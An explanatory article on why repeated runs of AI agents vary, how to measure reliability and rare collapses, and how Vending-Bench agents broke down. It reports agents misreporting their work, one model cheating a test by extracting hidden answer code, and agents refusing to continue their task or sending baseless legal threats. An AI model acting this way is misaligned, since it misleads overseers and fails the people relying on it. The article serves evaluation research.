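# Variation between repeated runs and rare collapses in tests of long-running AI agents

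## Why one run of an agent tells little

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly using tools, for example to search files or run code, with little or no human input. Two attempts at the same task by the same agent can end very differently. An agent managing a simulated vending-machine business may finish the year with a profit in one attempt, but stop trading halfway through the next and never recover. Testers who want to know how an agent behaves therefore repeat the task and look at the whole range of results, including the bad ones.

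### Agents, runs and scaffolds

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that developers turn it into an agent by adding software that supplies the goal and a list of tools, reads the model's reply, carries out any action it contains, and adds the result to the text for the next reply. This software is called a scaffold, though people who test agents on games often call it a "harness".

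A run is one complete attempt at a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A run's score reflects both the model and its scaffold, so the same model in another scaffold is in effect another agent. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything that happened in the run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

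A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long run can produce more text than fits. The scaffold then has to drop or summarise the older part. So that the agent can still use earlier information, the scaffold supplies tools for writing notes to a store outside the window and reading them back. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the store can be plain text, a table of labelled entries or a database that the agent searches by meaning. They conclude that an agent that keeps notes is no longer the same test object a week later, even if nobody has changed the software.

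### Where the variation comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a pseudo-random draw picks one. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate the draw with an invented support agent that receives a refund request. The agent has a 64% probability of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a human, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing. Over many runs with identical input, about one in five would begin by passing the case to a human. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%, and at 2.0 it falls to 45%. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

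Identical requests often produce different texts even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server with many users processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. This changes the last digits of the tokens' scores, which can swap two tokens that are almost tied. As a result, 1,000 identical requests to one model yielded 80 different texts. Thinking Machines eliminated the differences by fixing the order of the additions, but a job that normally took 26 seconds then took 42. More than a year later, *How Much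 Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the dependence on batches as an open problem for anyone who assumes that temperature 0 makes a test repeatable.

The environment also adds randomness. Web pages change, tools time out, and databases hold different entries from one day to the next. In customer service tests, a second language model often plays the customer, and its replies can vary too. Testers can remove some of this randomness. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset every database before each attempt so that no run started with data left over from an earlier one, but a deployed agent doesn't get these resets.

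### How a small difference grows

In a chat, sampling a different token usually changes the wording, but in an agent it can also change the action, because the scaffold treats tokens as instructions. Suppose that in the first round of a refund case, sampling leads the model to pass the case to a human in one run and to look up the order in another. The environment might then return a colleague's question in one run and an order record in the other. The scaffold adds the result to the context, so in the second round the model computes its probabilities from different text in each run, and the difference carries over into later rounds.

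*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent at temperature 0 on the same fault in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and fixed the fault.

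This case does not show that the divergence at token 94 caused the failure. Pairs of runs in these experiments almost always diverged within the first 1% of their length, so early divergence alone cannot distinguish the runs that fail from those that succeed. In one of the scaffolds, the strongest of the three models solved about 49% of its tasks in all five attempts, even though its runs also diverged almost immediately, so many differences evidently do not change the outcome. An agent that runs a test and sees it fail can go back and fix the mistake, but without such a signal it continues from the mistake.

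Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to differ more between repeated runs as runs grow longer, but they did not measure this. They tested three open-weight models on software repairs, using scaffolds that kept the full text of each run in context. An agent that relies on notes can also carry errors forward in them. If it wrongly records that a delivery has arrived, it will see the false entry every time it reads its notes, long after the original e-mail has dropped out of the context window.

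### Measuring a set of runs

Two hypothetical models each manage a simulated shop ten times, starting with $500 each time. The score is the money at the end of the run. Model A scores about the same every time, while Model B usually does well but sometimes loses everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results | $950 five times, $1,050 five times | $1,250 eight times, $0 twice |
| Mean | $1,000 | $1,000 |
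| Worst run | $950 | $0 |
| Standard deviation | $53 | $527 |
| Standard error | $17 | $167 |
| pass@1 (more than $500 at the end) | 100% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 99% |
| pass^3 | 100% | 51% |

The mean does not distinguish the two models here. The worst result tends to fall as testers make more runs, so it is unfair to compare the worst of five runs by one model with the worst of fifty by another.

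The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically lies from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The two are easy to confuse, which can lead readers to underestimate the risk of a collapse. A hundred runs of model B would reduce its standard error to roughly $53, but the next run would be just as likely to end with nothing.

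The remaining measures require a pass mark, which here is any final balance above the starting $500. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 80% for model B. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For model B with three attempts, that is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for the same three attempts is 0.8³, or 51%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on to succeed every time.

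These powers are correct only if the true success rate is 80%, but a tester knows only that eight of ten runs succeeded. The usual estimate of pass^3 therefore counts combinations of runs. There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of ten, and all three runs succeeded in 56 of them, which gives 47%.

The results also depend on the choice of pass mark. If it were raised to $1,200, model A would fail every time, while the figures for model B would not change. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, counts a task towards pass@k if the best of its k scores reaches the threshold, and towards pass^k if the worst does. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 noticeably changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the old order and the new.

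Four times in five, a tester who ran each invented model once would see B finish well ahead of A and conclude that B had no problems. One time in five, the tester would conclude that B was worthless. Both conclusions would be wrong, and the tester could not tell that from one run of each model.

Real models, too, can differ far more in consistency than in average success. Li and colleagues gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds and changes to bookings, with 20 attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, in 57.37%, a gap of nine percentage points. But Opus 5 solved 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and Kimi-K3 only 17.60%, a gap of thirty points. If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about one task in 3,500. Its failures were therefore concentrated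 on particular tasks, about half of the set. On the tasks that it did not solve every time, its success rate was about 36%. The equivalent rate for Kimi-K3 was about 48%, over a much larger share of the tasks. The tasks were short, averaging four to nine actions, so the comparison gives no evidence about breakdowns late in a long run.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put the distinction between tasks and runs into a formula. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) is

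(τ² + s²/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task and s² how much the result of a single attempt varies on one task. More attempts shrink only the second term. Many tests of long-running agents consist of one task, a single simulated business or a single game. A hundred runs of such a test would pin down how the agent does in that business, and would leave open how it would do in another.

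### Mediocrity, collapse and harmful conduct

A low average can come from an agent that does a middling job every time. Repeating the task does not help such an agent, because its results depend mostly on the model's ability rather than luck. For example, in one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to find this pattern by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

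A low average score can come from an agent that usually does well but occasionally collapses. In a collapse, which some researchers call a "meltdown", the agent stops making useful progress and does not recover. A poor score alone does not prove a collapse. An agent running a shop might lose money because it keeps trading at bad prices, or because it has collapsed and stopped ordering stock, and only the transcript shows which. The remedies also differ. A second attempt will usually rescue a task that ended in collapse, provided the first attempt did no lasting damage.

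A run can be harmful even if it scores well. A harmful run is one in which the agent does damage or takes actions that nobody authorised, whether or not it completes the task. An agent running a simulated shop could raise its final balance by withholding refunds that it owes, and a score in dollars would count this as success. A test detects such harm only if it checks for it. The checks that Li and colleagues wrote fail a run that makes the right refund but also alters another customer's record. In about a tenth of the failures they analysed, the agent had changed records and left them in the wrong state, in some cases while reporting that all was well. A test can also fail a run that served the customer well. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have, but failed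 the test as written.

Milletarì and Kundu therefore treat success rates as a complement to judging how severe failures are, and they cite earlier work in which gains in capability did not bring comparable gains in reliability. This can happen when only the good runs improve. If model B's eight good runs rose from $1,250 to $1,500 and the other two still ended at zero, its mean would rise to $1,200, but it would collapse just as often. Only repeated runs can show whether newer models have improved in this way or have also eliminated the worst runs. It is harder to say how collapses affect danger. An agent that tends to break down may fail to complete a harmful plan, but someone who can try again needs only one success, so pass@k becomes the relevant measure. An agent with access to a bank account or a production database can also do harm by breaking down, even if it has no harmful plan.

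## What probability theory says about rare collapses

Five simulated years in business, each a separate run without a collapse, are only weak evidence that an agent doesn't collapse. What those runs imply for a longer task also depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run, whether the agent can recover from a bad spell, and whether its failures are independent of one another.

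### How many clean runs are enough

If each run collapses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that collapses in one run out of five on average therefore has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of completing five runs without a collapse, so about one in three testers who ran it five times would miss the problem.

Statisticians set the upper bound on the collapse rate p after five clean runs at the rate that would produce five clean runs only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. After six clean runs, the bound is 39%. The best guess is much lower than these bounds. Someone who initially considered every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely would, after six clean runs, estimate a one-in-eight chance of a collapse in the seventh.

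The bound falls slowly, roughly as 3 divided by the number of runs. It takes 59 clean runs to bring it down to 5%, and 299 to reach 1%. Running a long task that many times is expensive. The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one run at $104 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with the larger GPT-6 Astra.

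| Runs, all clean | Upper bound on the collapse rate | Cost with GPT-6 Sol | Cost with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $520 | $4,050 |
| 6 | 39% | $624 | $4,860 |
| 59 | 5% | $6,136 | $47,790 |
| 299 | 1% | $31,096 | $242,190 |

Andon Labs makes six runs per model. At $476 a run, 59 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $28,000.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose an older model collapses in two runs out of five and a newer one in none. If the models were equally reliable, the two collapses would be equally likely to fall on any two of the ten runs. There are 45 such pairs. In 10 of them both runs belong to the older model, and in another 10 both belong to the newer one. Chance alone would therefore produce a split this uneven 20 times in 45, which is the p-value of 0.44 that Fisher's exact test gives. If the newer model had no collapses in five runs,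 the older one would need at least four in five for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold.

A tester needs about 75 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a collapse rate of 20% and one of 5%, or closer to 90 with Fisher's test, which is more cautious. For GPT-6 Sol and Astra, 75 runs each would cost $68,550. If the newer model had only halved the rate, from 20% to 10%, the tester would need about 200 runs of each.

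A collapse rate records only whether each run collapsed, so it uses less information than an average of the runs' scores. A test large enough to rank models by profit can therefore be far too small to rank them by collapses. Pooling several models helps only partly. If ten models each had six runs without a collapse, the upper bound on their average collapse rate would be about 5%, but any one of them could still collapse much more often.

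### Longer tasks under a constant hazard

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to fail. The hazard is the chance that a run still working now fails in the next step or unit of time. In the simplest model it stays the same throughout. If the agent fails with probability h at each step, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. In continuous time, with a hazard of λ, the chance of surviving to time t is

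S(t) = e^(−λt)

The probability of survival therefore falls to p at time −ln(p)/λ, which is 0.693/λ for 50% and 0.223/λ for 80%. The ratio of the second time to the first is 0.32 whatever the hazard λ, so an agent should be able to handle tasks about a third as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of surviving each of three stretches has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of surviving all three.

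Figures from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, can be used to test this prediction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR measured the length of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. These lengths are human working times, so an agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

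Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's results. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord expected this because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. He took the good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

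The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given the noise in the data, the ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts the ratios between 0.17 and 0.25, all below the prediction. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was much further below it. On METR's older set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

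Some of that gap may be noise. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate, and 2.3 times on the newer task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. Even in the newer set, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

The usual next step after a constant hazard is the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

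S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. When the hazard falls, a run that has lasted a long time is less likely to collapse soon than one that has just begun.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had found k significantly below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6, compared with an estimate of 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point of a task, but the shape of the curve had hardly changed over the years.

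With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figures than 0.32. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would require a k of about 0.48, so Ord had expected its k to be closer to the human value, but the fit gave it about the same k as other models. This puzzled him, and he suspected there was too little data on any single model.

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard helps an agent on tasks longer than its 50% horizon but hurts it on short tasks that have to succeed nearly every time. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would complete tasks of about four minutes with 99% reliability. With k at 0.6, the same agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about 15 seconds, because so much of the risk comes at the start.

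METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines with length. It fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two are almost identical in the middle, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible of the two before seeing any data, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Kwa and colleagues could not measure horizons with confidence even at 95%. Rare failures are therefore the part of the curve that depends most on a choice of formula and least on observed runs.

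### What METR's curve averages over

All these fits describe how success declines from short tasks to different, longer ones. They don't measure whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a single run.

METR's current set has 228 software tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. METR then fits one curve per model through its results on all tasks, with the logarithm of the time humans take on the horizontal axis. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the standard fit corresponds to treating all runs as independent once the task's length is known. They call that assumption "certainly wrong", though the curve may still be right on average.

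Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how much their results vary between runs. For example, one hypothetical agent might complete half of all four-hour tasks every time and never complete the others, while another has a 50% chance on every four-hour task. Both succeed in half of their runs at that length, so both have a 50% horizon of four hours. But two runs of the same task would always have the same result for the first agent, and would have different results half the time for the second.

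The same averaging can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and ten hours on the easy half. A tester who pools them would find an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hazard seems to fall because the hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, so almost all the successes that remain at longer lengths come from the easy tasks.

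Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Zhao (2026), in the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves in general that whenever a log-logistic curve has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, a falling, a constant and a rising hazard within tasks can all produce exactly that curve. The figures for Opus 4.5 fall well within this range. They are evidence against a single constant hazard shared by all tasks, but they do not show that the agent's hazard falls as it works.

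Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task, since either way the agent spends two hours at the same risk. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of the long task would be safer than the first, so two one-hour runs would have the same chance of both succeeding as a single run of more than two hours. If the hazard rose, the equivalent single run would be shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the probability that two runs of a task of length t both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t), so k can be read from the horizontal distance between the curves that plot one-run and two-run success against task length.

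Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older data. In the newer data, they did so for three out of five models when Zhao compared only runs made on separate occasions. But the effect disappeared for the ten strongest newer models when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. An earlier analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

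The method assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time, the hazard will appear to rise even if the agent neither degrades nor accumulates errors. A rising hazard is therefore not enough to conclude that agents become more error-prone as they work. To address this, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, but METR's data do not include such runs.

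METR's newest figures do not settle the matter, because METR has too few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that the horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving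 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), again described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Horizons measured on a test suite may not apply to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. The 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

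### Agents that recover

So far we have assumed that failures are permanent. But an agent that runs a business for a year can also make a mistake, lose track of its stock for a few days, and then recover. A model with two states, working and confused, shows how much the possibility of recovery matters.

Suppose a working agent has a 1% chance each day of becoming confused, and never recovers once it does. The chance that it is still working after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%. Half of the runs fail within 69 days. The average run has only about 96 working days in the year, with a standard deviation of about 90.

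Now let a confused agent have a 20% chance each day of returning to work. If a share w of all runs is working today, tomorrow's share is

0.99w + 0.20(1 − w)

The share stops changing when the two flows balance, with 1% of the working runs equal to 20% of the confused ones. The balance point is w = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, and the share gets close to it within two or three weeks. The average run now has about 348 working days, with a standard deviation of only about 12.

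The agent in the second case becomes confused just as easily as in the first. Its chance of a year without any confusion is still 3%, and it has three or four confused spells a year, each lasting five days on average. Recovery alone has removed most of the spread between runs. But the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the agent recovers. With a 2% daily chance of recovery instead of 20%, the agent would be confused in a third of the runs at any time.

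Two agents with the same average result could therefore need different fixes. If an agent rarely fails but never recovers, a scaffold that detects the failure and restarts the agent could help more than a better model. An agent that fails often but recovers quickly may gain little from such a scaffold.

Real confusion can also do permanent damage, for example if the agent spends all its money before it recovers. If a confused agent has a 1% daily chance of going bankrupt and the same 20% daily chance of recovering, only about one spell of confusion in 21 ends in bankruptcy. But about 15% of runs go bankrupt within a year. A tester with six runs would see no bankruptcies more than a third of the time.

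Final scores are not enough to estimate the two rates. At the end of the year, about 5% of the runs in the original model are in a confused spell, and their final state looks like a collapse although most would have recovered within days. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead detects breakdowns from the transcript, using a measure that flags when the pattern of the agent's five most recent tool calls suddenly becomes disorderly. This gives the start of a breakdown but does not record whether the agent later returned to useful work. To estimate the recovery rate, a tester has to follow each run past its first breakdown.

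Khanal and colleagues expect errors to be linked over time, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". The same is true in the two-state model, where an agent that is confused today has an 80% chance of being confused tomorrow, compared with 1% for an agent that is working. Treating each day as independent would give the right average share of working days but greatly underestimate the chance of a long stretch of confused days.

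### Failures that cluster by task

The sample-size bounds assumed that runs fail independently of each other, which allows their success probabilities to be multiplied. The overall success rate of a test with many tasks cannot simply be multiplied in this way.

An early example is tau-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customer-service requests. Khanal and colleagues cite its results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks. If every attempt had succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, but the measured rate was 25%.

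The failures clustered on particular tasks, as they did for Claude Opus 5 on the office tasks of Li and colleagues. The two figures would arise, for instance, if GPT-4o always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance of solving each of the others. The overall average would be 61%, and nearly all the perfect records would come from the tasks it always solved. Other combinations of success rates would also fit.

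Results can cluster by task even when the attempts are independent, because attempts at the same task share the same difficulty and so can agree more often than attempts at different tasks. If a model has a 100% chance of success on one task and a 20% chance on another, its average is 60%. Squaring that average gives 36%, but the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed, averaged over the two tasks, is (1 + 0.04)/2, or 52%.

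METR's tasks show the same pattern. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent draws. Much of the uncertainty about whether an agent will complete a four-hour task is therefore uncertainty about which four-hour task it gets. Repeated attempts also help less than the average success rate suggests on tasks that the agent nearly always fails, including when the person making them has harmful aims.

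Clustering reduces the information in a set of runs. In the simple picture of GPT-4o above, eight attempts at a single task give about as much information about GPT-4o's average success rate as three attempts at different tasks. The loss could be greater for collapses. The formula for 60 independent runs without a collapse gives an upper bound of 5% on the risk, but if all 60 runs were on tasks that never cause a collapse, they would provide no information about the risk on a more difficult task.

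A test with only one task, such as a single simulated business, avoids this problem. The bounds of 39% after six clean runs and 5% after 59 then apply to that business, provided that nothing else links the runs. Runs started at the same time may all collapse because of an overloaded server or a broken tool, or may all avoid such a fault. Zhao looked for such links in METR's data by comparing pairs of runs started close together with pairs started further apart. The two kinds of pairs agreed about equally often, but the check would usually have missed a modest correlation of 0.1. Testers can lower this risk without paying more in fees by spreading their runs over several days.

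## The first vending-machine simulation and how its runs collapsed

Much of the interest in collapsing agents goes back to Vending-Bench, the predecessor of Vending-Bench 2. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published this small, single-task study in February 2025. They had nine language models run the same simulated vending-machine business, and every model, including those that earned the most on average, had runs that went badly off course.

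Those models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, have long been superseded, so the results do not describe current agents. The transcripts are still useful because they show step by step how a run can collapse even when it contains no difficult problem. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Backlund recalled that almost nobody noticed the paper for the first two months, until someone else's post about it spread around Easter. Anthropic later named Vending-Bench as the test that led to its experiment with a real shop.

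### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine at its location. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by e-mail and sets prices. A second agent does the physical work that a person would do at a real machine, such as filling it and collecting the cash. Other language models play the suppliers and have no instructions to cheat. The customers never speak, and a simple formula calculates sales from a language model's estimate of how strongly demand for each product depends on its price, with some randomness and adjustments for weekends and weather. Backlund said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that any adult could do the job.

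The scaffold kept only the latest 30,000 tokens of the run in context. The agent could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database searchable by meaning. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the models mostly added notes to the scratchpad and never reread them. The human who played the simulation used the scratchpad for things like account numbers and suppliers' addresses.

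A run could last up to 2,000 messages. Whenever the agent replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent a standard reminder to continue its mission by using its tools, and these reminders counted towards the limit.

Nobody told the models about the message limit, but it affected their scores. An agent that used fewer messages per simulated day got more days to sell. Petersson said that the best runs of Grok 4, a model tested later, covered perhaps three times as much simulated time as others for this reason. The final amount of money therefore depends on both how long and how well an agent traded. Vending-Bench 2 instead runs for a fixed simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

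### Five runs per model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored each run by the agent's final net worth, which is its money plus the purchase price of any unsold goods.

| | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 5 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 1 |

Sonnet and o3-mini each made a profit in at least three of their five runs, but Sonnet sold nothing in one of its runs. If that was the run that ended with $476, the other four averaged about $2,650, more than three times what the human made.

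The weaker models' averages came mostly from a few good runs. One of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs succeeded, and the other four failed within days without making a sale. GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in two of its five runs.

One of only five runs had no sales, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such runs is about 0.5% to 72%.

The worst net worth is also a poor measure of how badly a run failed. An agent that stops trading loses only the daily fee, so a hundred days of doing nothing cost $200. If it also stops using the tools that move the simulated calendar forward, it doesn't pay the fee at all. Goods it bought but never put on sale still count towards its score. An agent that stops trading in its second week can therefore finish ahead of one that trades for months at a small loss.

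Andon Labs first ranked models on the leaderboard by their average result, and later by their worst run, because Petersson thought this was a better measure of how badly a model could fail. Claude Sonnet 4's worst result was $444, lower than the $476 of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Petersson described Sonnet 4 as more stable, with none of the older model's spectacular failures.

The comparison with people is even weaker. Backlund and Petersson expected human results to vary much less than the models', but they had only one person's run and so could not measure any variation. Their main evidence was that this person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. That may well be right, since the task is easy for an adult, but it is one player's guess about runs that never took place. The human also missed that sales were better on certain days, which Sonnet noticed.

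### An order that had not arrived yet

Most of the failures began when the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. After placing an order, the agent received an e-mail with the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it told the second agent to put the goods in the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, and when the goods were not yet in stock, the second agent reported an error.

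At this point very little had gone wrong. A person would probably have waited for the delivery confirmation e-mail or checked the stock again that evening. The agents instead came up with an explanation for the error and acted on it, often without checking again whether the goods had come, so every later step was based on a false account of the business.

The shortest Sonnet run is the best-known example. When the agent could not fill the machine, it wrote that the business had suffered a complete system failure and announced that it was closing down. Petersson explained that the agent wanted to keep its remaining money, but the simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily $2 fee continued. The agent now also falsely believed that the business was closed and that nobody had any right to charge it. It reported the fee to various departments as unauthorised, and then to the FBI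 as cybercrime.

The agent got no reply because the simulation did not include an FBI. When it was reminded to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement. A later message, under the heading of the fundamental laws of reality, declared the business physically non-existent. The replies after that described only silence, and the last one, at message 1,076, was empty. By the agent's count, the supposed thieves had taken $24 and left $476, which equals Sonnet's worst net worth.

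In other runs, the agents drew different conclusions from similar trouble. In the second-shortest Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the location, but the real problem was that it had not understood how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It e-mailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from thirty days to one second. In one e-mail it demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

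In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones and spent a long time looking for someone to resolve the problem. Then it stopped calling tools correctly. It said it would use the right tool to move to the next day, but only in ordinary text, which the scaffold could not execute. Each time the scaffold sent its reminder, the agent wrote almost the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, about half of them reminders, until the simulation ended.

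The scaffold may have contributed to this. Each failed attempt stayed in the context as another example of the wrong format, and models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the repeated reminder might be one reason the agents failed. He still counted such failures as information about the models, because an agent that can be derailed by a repeated message is far from very capable. But whether the scaffold or the model is at fault matters to someone deploying an agent, since a scaffold that recognised a tool call typed as text might have kept the o3-mini run going.

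Petersson also described some models as becoming "very stressed out" as their balance fell. In one of the paper's side experiments, Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee and starting balance, running GPT-4o mini five times per setting. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100, by which time the fees alone would have used up the $500 starting balance. But removing the fee did not increase sales, and the agent got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. At least for this model, then, a run could stall without the pressure of a fee.

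### A run that recovered

Some agents went off course and later recovered. A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash began like the others, but at message 245 the agent wrote that the business had failed and it could no longer continue. More than 700 messages later, it was still not running the business and was begging for something to do, offering to search for cat videos or write a screenplay.

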